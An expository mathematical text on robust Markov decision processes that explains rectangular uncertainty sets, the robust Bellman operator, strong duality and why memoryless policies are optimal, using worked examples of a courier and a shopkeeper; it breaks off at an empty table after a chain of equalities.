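# When Memoryless Policies Are Optimal in Robust Markov Decision Processes

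## The agent, the adversary and the question

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in a partly random world. At each step an agent sees the current state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves by chance to another state. In the standard version the agent knows the probabilities of these moves. In a robust Markov decision process it knows only a set that contains them, and it seeks a rule for choosing actions that does well even under the worst probabilities in that set. This matters because people usually estimate the probabilities from limited data, and a rule that is best for the estimate can do badly when the estimate is slightly wrong.

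An agent that knows the probabilities governing its world needs no memory, because some rule that looks only at the current state does as well as any rule that uses the whole past. It is not obvious that this still holds when the agent doesn't know the probabilities, since it might be able to learn about them from what it observes, and learning requires memory.

### States, rewards and policies

Let $S$ be a finite set of states and $A$ a finite set of actions. A transition kernel $P$ is a table that gives, for every state $s$ and action $a$, the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that the next state is $s'$. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ by way of $a$ earns the reward $r(s,a,s')$. An initial distribution $p_0$ fixes the chances of starting in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that follows the policy $\pi$ under the kernel $P$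 has the discounted return

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, the rewards from step $H$ onwards change the discounted return by at most $\gamma^H r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Many of the proofs use the fact that this bound goes to zero as $H$ grows.

A policy tells the agent what to do, and policies differ in how much they look at. Think of a doctor who sees the same patient every month. A history-dependent policy may use the whole file, that is, all past states and actions. A Markov policy uses only today's condition and the number of the visit. A stationary policy uses today's condition alone, though it may still toss a coin between two treatments. A stationary deterministic policy is a chart on the wall with one treatment for each condition. Each class contains the next:

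$$\Pi_{H}\supset\Pi_{M}\supset\Pi_{S}\supset\Pi_{SD}.$$

A problem with two states and two actions has four stationary deterministic policies, while a history-dependent policy for the same problem must specify what to do after each of 2,097,152 possible histories at step ten alone.

### Why a known kernel makes memory useless

For a single known kernel $P$, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal among all policies, including history-dependent ones. The same policy is optimal for every initial distribution, which makes it uniformly optimal. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) calls this the fundamental theorem of the subject.

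The reason is as follows. There is exactly one function $v$ on the states that satisfies the Bellman equation

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big)\quad\text{for every } s,$$

because the map from $v$ to the right-hand side shrinks distances by the factor $\gamma$ and so has a single fixed point. Let the agent choose in each state an action that attains the maximum. This policy is stationary and deterministic, and its return from $s$ is $v(s)$. Now take any rival, with as much memory as it likes. After any history that ends in $s$, the rival picks some mixture of actions, and the reward of one step plus $\gamma v$ of the next state is on average at most $v(s)$, since an average cannot exceed a maximum. Repeat this for $H$ steps: the rival's expected rewards up to then, plus $\gamma^H$ times the expected $v$ of the state it has reached, come to at most $v$ of the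 starting state. As $H$ grows the last term vanishes, and the rival has not done better.

For a fixed kernel, let $\mu(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that a policy visits the pair $(s,a)$. The return depends on the policy only through these frequencies. The stationary policy that picks $a$ in $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_b\mu(s,b)$ has the same frequencies, so every policy has a memoryless counterpart with the same return. But the frequencies depend on the kernel. A memoryless policy that matches a history-dependent policy under one kernel need not match it under another, and when an agent faces a whole set of kernels, there may be no single memoryless policy that matches it under all of them.

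### The adversary

The set of kernels that the agent must reckon with is the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. The robust problem is to find

$$\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_H}\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P),$$

the max-min value. A common choice of $\mathcal{P}$ is a statistical confidence region. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, build one from an observed history so that it contains the true kernel with a prescribed probability $1-\beta$. The best robust policy then earns at least its worst-case return with at least that probability, for the simple reason that whenever the true kernel lies in the set, the return under it cannot be below the minimum over the set.

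The formula is easier to understand as a game. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) describes a decision maker who chooses a policy and an adversary who observes the policy and responds with whatever hurts it most. The adversary represents the worst case and need not be a real opponent.

The basic adversary is static, meaning that it picks one kernel before the first step and never changes it. It knows the agent's policy, including the probabilities of any randomized actions, but not which actions will be drawn. The agent knows the uncertainty set but not which kernel was picked. It observes the states and actions, and a history-dependent policy can use what they reveal about the kernel. Other adversaries may change the kernel from step to step, either in response to the history or independently of it. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust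 Reinforcement Learning*, note that giving the agent more freedom cannot lower the max-min value, and giving the adversary more freedom cannot raise it.

What if the adversary had to commit first? The agent would then know the kernel when it chose its policy, and the result is the min-max value, $\inf_{P}\sup_{\pi}R(\pi,P)$. This is never smaller than the max-min value. Fix any policy $\pi'$ and any kernel $P'$ in the set. Then

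$$\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi',P)\ \le\ R(\pi',P')\ \le\ \sup_{\pi\in\Pi_H}R(\pi,P').$$

The left end does not depend on $P'$ and the right end does not depend on $\pi'$, so the largest left end is no bigger than the smallest right end, which proves the claim. This result is weak duality, and it means that moving second is never a disadvantage. Strong duality is the special case in which the two values are equal, so moving second is no advantage either.

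### Choices that are separate and choices that are linked

So far $\mathcal{P}$ could be any set of kernels. Most of the theory concerns sets with a product structure. Researchers call these sets rectangular after the simplest example, a rectangle, where the choice of one coordinate does not restrict the other.

An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if the adversary chooses separately for every state-action pair. Then $\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, where each $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is a set of distributions over next states. The set is s-rectangular if the adversary chooses separately for every state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. Then $\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s}$, where each element of $\mathcal{P}_s$ lists one distribution for each action. Every sa-rectangular set is s-rectangular, but the converse is false.

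Wiesemann's lecture slides, *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*, give a small example. In state 1, each of two actions leads to state 2 or state 3. If the first action leads to state 2 with an unknown probability $\xi_1$ and the second with an unrelated unknown probability $\xi_2$, the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. If one unknown $\xi$ governs both actions, the set is only s-rectangular. It is also only s-rectangular if the adversary must divide a fixed budget of distortion in each state among the actions.

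Some sets are neither. Iyengar describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent first learns whether it is green and later learns its colour. A single unknown number, the share of blue balls, determines the probabilities at both stages. If the adversary could choose that share separately at each stage, it could first assume there are no green balls, so that the ball is certainly not green, and then assume there are no blue ones, so that the ball is certainly red. But only a third of the balls are red. Treating linked uncertainty as rectangular can thus admit models that are known to be false.

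The difference between sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets is also substantive, as Wang and colleagues illustrate with a shop that manages its stock. The state is the stock $I_t$, the action is the order $a_t$, the random demand is $D_t$, and the next day's stock is $\max(I_t+a_t-D_t,\,0)$. The adversary chooses the law of demand. It is natural to let that law depend on the stock but not on the order, which gives an s-rectangular set. Under sa-rectangularity, the adversary may choose one law for large orders and another for small ones. Even if it fixes both laws in advance, each applies only after an order of that size, so the effect is the same as if the adversary had seen the order before choosing. It will then make demand low after a large order and high after a small one.

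In a one-day version, the shopkeeper orders little or much, demand is low or high, and the reward is 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. If the adversary knows the order, it always produces a mismatch, and the shopkeeper gets 0. If it does not know the order, the shopkeeper can randomize, ordering much with probability $x$. The expected reward is then $x$ if demand is high and $1-x$ if demand is low. The worst case is the smaller of the two, so the shopkeeper can guarantee an expected reward of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin. The sa-rectangular model, in which the adversary knows the order, never gives a value that is too high, but it is far too pessimistic here because customers do not know what the shop has ordered.

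### How the field came to the question

Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated the max-min problem as a game and offered a variant of policy iteration, the standard method of improving a policy round by round. Iyengar later complained that they had not shown that its evaluation step converges. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described the uncertainty by linear inequalities for each state and action and gave further algorithms. In Iyengar's judgement, none of these researchers saw how much depends on the structure of the adversary's choices. Two papers published in 2005 addressed this. Iyengar took the word "rectangularity" from the economists Epstein and Schneider, used it to mean that a choice made now does not limit the adversary's later choices, and showed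 that the main results of dynamic programming still hold under this condition. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) proved strong duality for sets that need not be convex and used it to derive a robust version of dynamic programming. Both papers used what are now called sa-rectangular sets. Wang and colleagues observe that the meaning of "rectangularity" has since shifted from time towards the links between states and actions. They credit the s-rectangular set to two independent sources, Le Tallec's 2007 thesis and a paper by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem that had circulated as a working paper in 2010.

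### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Does a stationary policy reach the max-min value? May one swap max and min? Do a best policy and a worst kernel exist at all? Proofs often settle all of these together, but they are different questions. A single line shows how the first two hang together:

$$\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_S}\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R\ \le\ \sup_{\pi\in\Pi_H}\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R\ \le\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_H}R\ =\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{SD}}R.$$

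The first inequality holds because every stationary policy is also a history-dependent policy. The second is weak duality. The final equality follows from the theorem about known kernels, because once the adversary has committed to a kernel, the agent knows it and gains nothing from memory.

Stationary policies suffice exactly when the left inequality is an equality. The inequality beside it determines whether max and min can be swapped, which is strong duality. The example of the shopkeeper who does not reveal the order shows that stationary policies can suffice without strong duality. There is only one decision, so memory doesn't help and a stationary policy is optimal, with value 1/2. But if demand had to commit first, the shopkeeper would match it and earn 1, so max and min can't be swapped.

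An implication does hold in the other direction, and it explains why so many proofs use duality. If the leftmost and rightmost values in the line are equal, everything between them is equal too, so memory does not help against a static adversary. This happens when the set is sa-rectangular, and also when it is s-rectangular and convex. Strong duality for history-dependent policies alone would not be enough, because the left inequality could still be strict.

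Existence is the easiest of the three in this setting. For a given policy, a worst kernel exists whenever $\mathcal{P}$ is compact, which for a set of kernels just means closed. The return truncated after $H$ steps is a polynomial in finitely many probabilities, and the remainder is uniformly small when $H$ is large, so the return is continuous in the kernel and attains its minimum. If $\mathcal{P}$ is not closed, existence can fail trivially. For example, if an action succeeds with probability $p$ and the agent knows only that $0 < p \le 1$, the worst-case success rate is 0, but no kernel in the set attains it.

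Grand-Clément shows that the agent has an optimal history-dependent policy for every nonempty uncertainty set, even one that is not closed. This holds because the space of such policies is compact in the appropriate sense, and the worst-case return, as an infimum of continuous functions, never drops below the limit of its values along a convergent sequence of policies. A best stationary policy exists by the same argument, but it may be worse than the best history-dependent one. The existence proof does not establish how much memory an optimal policy needs.

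If the set is closed, the min-max problem also has a solution, because the inner maximum is over finitely many stationary deterministic policies and is therefore continuous in the kernel. If strong duality also holds, a best policy $\pi^*$ and a kernel $P^*$ that solves the min-max problem form a saddle point, meaning each is a best response to the other. The worst-case return of $\pi^*$ then equals the best return any policy can achieve against $P^*$, and both equal $R(\pi^*,P^*)$, which lies between them.

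## An adversary that chooses separately for every state and action

The agent gains nothing from memory if a stationary policy guarantees the min-max value. When the adversary chooses separately for every state and action, some deterministic stationary policy always guarantees it.

A courier starts every trip at a depot, the state $s_0$, and takes either the motorway ($a_1$) or the back roads ($a_2$). The trip leads to the good state $G$, with reward 1, if the parcel arrives on time, and to the bad state $B$, with reward 0, if it arrives late. The courier returns to the depot from both states. The probability of arriving on time is between 0.6 and 0.9 on the motorway and between 0.5 and 1 on the back roads. The courier knows only these intervals, and the value of one probability does not restrict the other, so the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. The discount factor is 0.9. Both intervals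 have the midpoint 0.75, so the routes are equally good if the courier uses the midpoints as estimates, but the motorway is better in the worst case, where the probability of arriving on time is 0.6 on the motorway and 0.5 on the back roads.

### The robust Bellman operator

Suppose the game lasts one more step and then ends with a payment of $v(s')$ in whatever state $s'$ it has reached. The agent picks a probability $x(a)$ for each action, and the adversary answers with a kernel. The most that the agent can secure from state $s$ is

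$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{x\in\Delta(A)}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_{a}x(a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big),$$

where $\Delta(A)$ is the set of probability distributions over the actions and $\mathcal{P}$ is closed, so that the minimum exists. The map $T$, which turns one function on the states into another, is the robust Bellman operator.

The operator $T$ is monotone, meaning that if $u\le v$ in every state, then $Tu\le Tv$ in every state. Higher final payments cannot lower any of the averages in the formula, so they cannot lower the minimum of these averages or the maximum of the minima. If every final payment rises by $c$, every average rises by $\gamma c$ because the probabilities add up to 1, so $T(v+c)=Tv+\gamma c$.

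These two facts make $T$ a contraction, a map that brings any two functions closer together. Take any $u$ and $v$, and let $c=\|u-v\|$ be the largest difference between them in any state. Then $u\le v+c$, and therefore $Tu\le Tv+\gamma c$. The same holds with $u$ and $v$ exchanged, so

$$\|Tu-Tv\|\le\gamma\,\|u-v\|.$$

Therefore exactly one function $v^*$ satisfies $Tv^*=v^*$. There cannot be two, because $T$ would leave the distance between them unchanged, but $T$ shrinks the distance between any two different functions. Applying $T$ repeatedly from any starting function gives a sequence in which each change is at most $\gamma$ times the one before, so the sequence converges, and its limit is a fixed point.

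This argument requires neither a product structure nor convexity, so every closed uncertainty set has its $v^*$. However, $v^*$ need not be the value of the game. The operator lets the adversary choose independently in each state, so if the set links its choices across states, $v^*$ can be lower than the return the agent can secure.

### The adversary's own decision process

When the agent's stationary policy $\pi$ is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. In each state $s$, it chooses transition probabilities for the available actions. This choice determines the agent's expected reward in that step, which the adversary wants to keep low, and the probability $\sum_a\pi(s,a)P(s,a,s')$ of moving to each next state $s'$. Grand-Clément calls this decision process the adversarial MDP in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

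If the uncertainty set is a product over states, the adversary may combine its choices in different states as it likes. A stationary deterministic policy for the adversary then names one option for each state, and that is simply a kernel in $\mathcal{P}$. The theorem about known kernels therefore applies to the adversary. It may have infinitely many options in a state, but since the set is closed, there is always a best one, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The worst-case return of $\pi$ from each state is the unique solution $v^\pi$ of

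$$v^\pi(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_a\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^\pi(s')\big),$$

and one kernel attains this minimum from every starting state. Even an adversary that was free to change the kernel at every step could do no more damage to a stationary policy, as Iyengar proved.

For the courier the calculation is short. Suppose the policy and the kernel together give a probability $q$ of being on time on each trip. Then $v(G)=1+\gamma v(s_0)$ and $v(B)=\gamma v(s_0)$, so

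$$v(s_0)=\gamma\big(q+\gamma v(s_0)\big),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad v(s_0)=\frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma^2}\approx 4.74\,q.$$

The adversary chooses the lowest $q$ it can. If the courier always takes the motorway, the lowest $q$ is 0.6 and the worst-case return is about 2.84. If the courier always takes the back roads, these values are 0.5 and 2.37. If the courier tosses a fair coin before each trip to choose the route, they are 0.55 and 2.61.

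The same method does not work for a policy with memory, because the adversary's best choice in a state could then depend on how the agent got there. A static adversary must use the same kernel after every history. Showing that memory does not help therefore requires a different argument.

### One kernel that limits every policy

The claim is that for a closed sa-rectangular set, some stationary deterministic policy attains the max-min value from every starting distribution, and that this value equals the min-max value. For each state and action, let

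$$m(s,a)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^*(s')\big).$$

This is the worst that can follow from taking $a$ in $s$ if the payment afterwards is $v^*$.

The first step is to move the minimum inside the sum over actions. The agent's mixture $x$ gives a weighted sum with one term per action, and each term contains its own distribution $P(s,a,\cdot)$. Since the adversary chooses these distributions separately, it can minimize every term at once, so the minimum of the sum is $\sum_a x(a)\,m(s,a)$.

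The agent now has to maximize a weighted average of fixed numbers. No average exceeds the largest of them, so the agent may as well put all the weight on one action. The fixed-point equation becomes

$$v^*(s)=\max_{a}\,m(s,a).$$

Let $\pi^*$ choose an action that attains this maximum in every state. Then $v^*$ solves the adversary's equation for $\pi^*$. That equation has only one solution, so $v^*(s)$ is the worst-case return of $\pi^*$ from $s$.

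It remains to show that no policy can secure more. For every pair $(s,a)$, pick a distribution that attains the minimum in $m(s,a)$, and put all of them together into one table $P^*$. Because the set is sa-rectangular, this table belongs to $\mathcal{P}$. The construction did not refer to the agent's mixture at all: whatever the agent does at this step, the same distributions are worst. Under $P^*$ every action is worth exactly $m(s,a)$, so

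$$v^*(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P^*(s,a,s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^*(s')\big).$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the single kernel $P^*$. By the theorem about known kernels, $v^*(s)$ is the best return from $s$ that any policy can achieve under $P^*$, even with full memory of the past. So $\pi^*$ achieves at least $v^*(s)$ under every kernel, and no policy achieves more than $v^*(s)$ under $P^*$. By weak duality, the max-min and min-max values from $s$ both equal $v^*(s)$, so memory does not help and $(\pi^*,P^*)$ is a saddle point. The same pair works from every state, and therefore for every starting distribution. If the set is not closed, one can apply the theorem to its closure. Since returns are continuous in the kernel, the two values and the optimal policy stay the same, though the original set may not contain a worst kernel.

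The kernel $P^*$ need not be the worst one for every policy, because it is built on the values $v^*$, which assume that the agent plays well later on. Suppose an action leads to $X$ or $Y$ with unknown probabilities. In $X$ the agent can choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, while $Y$ always gives 1/2. $P^*$ favors $Y$, but $X$ is worse for an agent that would choose 0 there. As Grand-Clément notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the proof only needs $P^*$ to be built on $v^*$.

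Nilim and El Ghaoui stated the duality result for stationary policies in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, with costs instead of rewards. Iyengar allowed countably many states and actions. With infinitely many actions there may be no best one, but for every $\varepsilon>0$ some stationary policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Wang and colleagues trace the theorem to the one-step equation. If swapping max and min leaves its solution unchanged, the value of the whole game does not depend on what either side remembers.

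### Why the courier should not experiment

The theorem shows that the courier cannot raise the max-min value by trying the back roads to see how good they are. Iyengar was therefore mistaken, for this value, when he remarked in the 2004 version of his paper that stationary play is not optimal against a static adversary. He recommended what he called universal policies, citing Cover's work on investment strategies that adapt to past results.

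The courier's problem shows why. In the worst kernel, the motorway is on time with probability 0.6 and the back roads with probability 0.5. A courier who tries the back roads on the first trip loses 0.1 in expected reward one step later, which is worth 0.09 at the start. Nothing the courier could discover under this kernel would make up for the loss, so the guarantee falls from 2.84 to at most 2.75. By the same reasoning, any policy that takes the back roads with positive probability at any time under this kernel guarantees less than 2.84.

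Experimenting can still help when the environment is better than the worst case. If the back roads are always on time, a courier who discovers this can earn far more than one who never leaves the motorway. But the max-min value depends only on the worst case, so rewarding good performance in better cases requires a different objective.

### Why convexity does not matter

Now suppose that the motorway's probability is either 0.6 or 0.9 and the back roads' probability is either 0.5 or 1. The uncertainty set then has only four kernels and is no longer convex. The table gives the return from the depot in each case.

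| On time by motorway | On time by back roads | Always motorway | Always back roads | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.84 | 2.37 | 2.84 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.84 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.26 | 2.37 | 4.26 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.26 | 4.74 | 4.74 |

If the courier commits first, the motorway guarantees 2.84 and the back roads 2.37, so the max-min value is 2.84. If the adversary commits first, it picks the row with the smallest entry in the last column, which is also 2.84. Removing everything between the endpoints has changed neither value.

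This holds in general because $m(s,a)$ is the minimum of a linear function of the probabilities. A linear function on an interval is smallest at an endpoint. Likewise, its minimum over any closed set of distributions equals its minimum over the set's convex hull, which includes all mixtures of the set's members. Adding or removing such mixtures for a given state and action therefore leaves the operator $T$ and $v^*$ unchanged. The adversary gains nothing from mixtures, because the unmixed distribution that is worst for an action is worst no matter how often the agent takes that action.

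Finite sets are also practical. An analyst might have $K$ scenarios for what follows each action, perhaps from different experts. Nilim and El Ghaoui point out that the robust calculation then takes about $K$ times as long as the ordinary one, since one can try every scenario.

### Robust value iteration

The contraction property also provides a way to compute $v^*$. Start with any function $v_0$, such as zero in every state, and repeat $v_{t+1}=Tv_t$. For an sa-rectangular set, each update solves a separate minimization for every state and action and then takes the largest result in each state. The error shrinks at a known rate:

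$$\|v^*-v_t\|\le\gamma^t\,\|v^*-v_0\|.$$

This bound contains the unknown $v^*$, so it does not tell the user when to stop. The size of the latest change does. By the triangle inequality, $\|v^*-v_t\|\le\|Tv^*-Tv_t\|+\|Tv_t-v_t\|$, and the first term on the right is at most $\gamma\|v^*-v_t\|$. Hence

$$\|v^*-v_t\|\le\frac{\|Tv_t-v_t\|}{1-\gamma}.$$

Once the error in $v_t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, choosing in each state an action that attains the maximum in $Tv_t$ gives a policy whose worst-case return is within $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum. The factor 2 arises because the error can make the best action look worse than it is and another action look better than it is.

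For the courier, the iteration gives the depot a value of 0 after one update, 0.54 after two and 0.98 after four. After 50 updates the value is within 0.015 of its limit. The right policy, which takes the motorway, appears after one update, because $G$ already has a higher value than $B$ and the motorway has the better worst case.

The number of updates needed depends mainly on the discount factor. If the first update changes the estimate by 1 and the required accuracy is 0.01, a bound in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* guarantees that 70 updates are enough for $\gamma=0.9$ and 922 for $\gamma=0.99$. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, therefore prefer methods that alternate between improving a policy and evaluating it, which tend to be faster in practice when $\gamma$ is close to 1. But the evaluation step must now solve the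 adversary's decision process, whereas the ordinary method only solves a system of linear equations. Stopping this step early leaves errors in the adversary's minimization, which can make some versions of the method cycle forever.

Linear programming, another standard method for known kernels, is harder to extend to the robust problem. With a known kernel, the optimal value function is the smallest $v$ that satisfies one linear inequality for each state and action. In the robust problem, the right-hand side of each inequality is a minimum of linear functions, and Iyengar observed that the resulting problem is not convex. If each $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is a polytope, a linear program can solve the robust problem, but its number of variables grows exponentially with the number of states.

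Robust value iteration itself requires a moderate amount of computation. In Iyengar's experiments on random problems with 500 states, 10 actions and $\gamma=0.9$, robust and ordinary value iteration both needed a little over 150 updates, but the robust version took nearly twice as long because of the inner minimizations. With 2,000 states, it took almost five times as long.

### The price of separate choices

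An sa-rectangular adversary in effect sees each action first, as in the shopkeeper's case. Ho and colleagues think such an adversary has too much power and often leads to overly cautious policies. The problem can get worse when the uncertainty set consists of intervals, which Nilim and El Ghaoui warn may describe statistical uncertainty very poorly. In the courier's case, suppose each true probability has a 5% chance of lying at or below the lower end of its interval. If the two estimates are independent, there is only a 1 in 400 chance that both do, yet the robust policy is based on this case.

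One experiment suggests that guarding against the worst case can sacrifice little reward. Iyengar simulated three problems in which an agent decides in each period whether to stop and collect a reward or pay to continue. With uncertainty sets at the 95% confidence level, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimated probabilities were correct, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. He called these results preliminary. They also provide little evidence about how much reward is lost by letting the adversary choose separately for each action, because only the decision to continue has an uncertain outcome in a stopping problem, so the model omits no links between actions.

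The courier's problem shows how much leaving out such links can lower the guaranteed return. Suppose exactly one route has roadworks. If they are on the motorway, the probabilities of being on time are 0.6 by motorway and 1 by the back roads. If they are on the back roads, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. The sa-rectangular model leaves out this link and allows for roadworks on both routes at once, so its optimal policy takes the motorway on every trip, with a guaranteed return of 2.84. But a courier who takes the motorway with probability 5/8 is on time with probability 0.75 wherever the roadworks are. This guarantees a return of 3.55, which is 25% more.

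## An adversary whose choices are linked within each state

In the roadworks case, a courier who takes the motorway with probability 5/8 on every trip is guaranteed a return of 3.55. Whether a courier with a memory could guarantee more depends on how the road crew works. Suppose the crew picks a route afresh before each trip, choosing the back roads with a fixed probability $t$ that the courier does not know. The courier is then on time with probability $0.6+0.3t$ on the motorway and $1-0.5t$ on the back roads. The same $t$ determines the probabilities for both actions at the depot, so the uncertainty set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular. It is also convex, because $t$ can be any number from 0 to 1.

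If $t=1/2$, both routes are on time with probability 0.75, so every policy returns 3.55, whichever route the courier takes and whatever the courier remembers. No policy can therefore guarantee more than 3.55, and the memoryless policy that guarantees 3.55 is optimal. Every closed, convex, s-rectangular set contains a kernel under which no policy returns more than the best memoryless policy guarantees, although that kernel need not make all actions equally good.

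### The theorem

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be closed, convex and s-rectangular, and let $v^*$ be the fixed point of the robust Bellman operator $T$, which exists because $T$ is a contraction. Then, with $P$ ranging over $\mathcal{P}$,

$$\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_H}\inf_{P}R(\pi,P)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_S}\min_{P}R(\pi,P)=\min_{P}\max_{\pi\in\Pi_S}R(\pi,P)=\sum_s p_0(s)\,v^*(s).$$

The first equality means that some stationary policy is optimal among all history-dependent policies. The second is strong duality. The third lets us compute the value from $v^*$. We can also find an optimal policy from $v^*$, because a stationary policy is uniformly optimal exactly when its action probabilities attain the maximum in $(Tv^*)(s)$ in every state $s$.

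Wang and colleagues credit Le Tallec with the result for stationary agents, and credit Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, and Xu and Mannor, with extending it to agents that remember the past. The theorem needs one more condition than in the sa-rectangular case, convexity, and its conclusion is weaker because the optimal stationary policy may have to randomize.

### Why the usual minimax theorem does not apply

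In 1928, von Neumann proved the first theorem that allows max and min to be swapped, and Sion later extended it. Sion's theorem concerns a function $f(x,y)$ that one side maximizes over $x$ and the other minimizes over $y$. Both $x$ and $y$ must range over compact convex sets, and $f$ must be continuous in each variable. The function must also be quasi-concave in $x$, meaning that the set of $x$ with $f(x,y)\ge c$ is convex for every $y$ and every number $c$. It must be quasi-convex in $y$, meaning that the set of $y$ with $f(x,y)\le c$ is convex for every $x$ and $c$. Under these conditions, $\max_x\min_y f=\min_y\max_x f$.

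The stationary policies form a compact convex set, and so does $\mathcal{P}$. But the return $R(\pi,P)$ need not be quasi-concave in the policy, as Grand-Clément shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* with a small maze. From the entrance, action $a_1$ leads to room 1 and $a_2$ leads to room 2. In room 1, $a_1$ leads to the prize and $a_2$ to a dead end. In room 2, these outcomes are swapped. Always playing $a_1$ reaches the prize, and so does always playing $a_2$. The average of these two policies chooses each action with probability 1/2, both at the entrance and in the room, so it ends up in the dead end half the time. The set of policies that are certain to reach the prize therefore contains both original policies but not their midpoint, so it is not convex.

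The adversary has the same difficulty, because the return is not quasi-convex in the kernel either. Suppose the adversary controls the moves in the maze and wants the agent to reach the dead end. One kernel sends the agent from the entrance to room 1 and from there to the dead end, while room 2 leads to the prize. A second kernel swaps the roles of the two rooms. The agent never reaches the prize under either kernel, but it does half the time under their average.

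Both failures occur because the probabilities of choices made in different states multiply. If an agent plays $a_1$ with probability $x$ at the entrance and with probability $y$ in room 1, it reaches the prize through room 1 with probability $xy$. Longer paths give products of more probabilities.

### Swapping max and min in a single state

No such products arise when the game lasts one step. Fix a state $s$ and a function $v$ that gives the payment after the step. Let

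$$q_P(a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big)$$

be the value of action $a$ under the kernel $P$. An agent that mixes its actions with probabilities $x(a)$ gets $\sum_a x(a)\,q_P(a)$. This is linear in $x$ when $P$ is fixed and linear in $P$ when $x$ is fixed, so Sion's theorem applies:

$$\max_{x\in\Delta(A)}\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_a x(a)\,q_P(a)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\max_a q_P(a).$$

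The linear case also has a short direct proof that shows the role of convexity. Let $w$ be the right-hand side. Each kernel $P$ gives a list $q_P$ with one number per action, and because $\mathcal{P}$ is convex, these lists form a convex set $Q$. The lists whose entries are all below $w$ also form a convex set. The two sets are disjoint because $w$ is the lowest the adversary can make the largest entry.

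A hyperplane separates any two disjoint convex sets, so there are weights $x(a)$, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of any list in $Q$ is at least as large as that of any list in the other set. No weight is negative, because entries in the other set can be arbitrarily low, and a negative weight would make the weighted sums in that set arbitrarily large. The weights can therefore be scaled to add up to 1. The other set contains lists with all entries arbitrarily close to $w$, so every list in $Q$ has a weighted sum of at least $w$. An agent that uses these weights as its action probabilities secures $w$ against every kernel, and by weak duality it cannot secure more.

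### From one state to the whole game

To carry the swap over to the infinite game, the proof rewrites the return as a problem with one inequality per state. For a stationary policy $\pi$ and a kernel $P$, let

$$(T^{\pi,P}v)(s)=\sum_a\pi(s,a)\,q_P(a).$$

This map is a monotone contraction, and its fixed point gives the return of $\pi$ under $P$ from each state. The fixed point is also the smallest $v$ that satisfies $v\ge T^{\pi,P}v$. Indeed, applying the map repeatedly to both sides of this inequality gives a decreasing sequence that starts at $v$ and converges to the fixed point, so the fixed point cannot exceed $v$. Writing $p_0\cdot v$ for $\sum_s p_0(s)v(s)$, one therefore has

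$$R(\pi,P)=\min\{p_0\cdot v:\ v\ge T^{\pi,P}v\}.$$

Strong duality now follows from a chain of equalities. Here $\pi$ ranges over the stationary policies and $P$ over $\mathcal{P}$, and we take a maximum or minimum inside an inequality separately in each state.

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi}\min_{P}R(\pi,P)
&=\max_{\pi}\min_{P}\min\{p_0\cdot v:\ v\ge T^{\pi,P}v\} &&(1)\\
&=\max_{\pi}\min\{p_0\cdot v:\ v\ge \min_{P}T^{\pi,P}v\} &&(2)\\
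&=\min\{p_0\cdot v:\ v\ge \max_{\pi}\min_{P}T^{\pi,P}v\} &&(3)\\
&=\min\{p_0\cdot v:\ v\ge \min_{P}\max_{\pi}T^{\pi,P}v\} &&(4)\\
&=\min_{P}\min\{p_0\cdot v:\ v\ge \max_{\pi}T^{\pi,P}v\} &&(5)\\
&=\min_{P}\max_{\pi}\min\{p_0\cdot v:\ v\ge T^{\pi,P}v\} &&(6)\\
&=\min_{P}\max_{\pi}R(\pi,P). &&(7)
\end{aligned}$$

Lines 1 and 7 only restate the return. The table gives the reason for each of the others.

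| Line | What happens | Why it is allowed |
|---|---|---|
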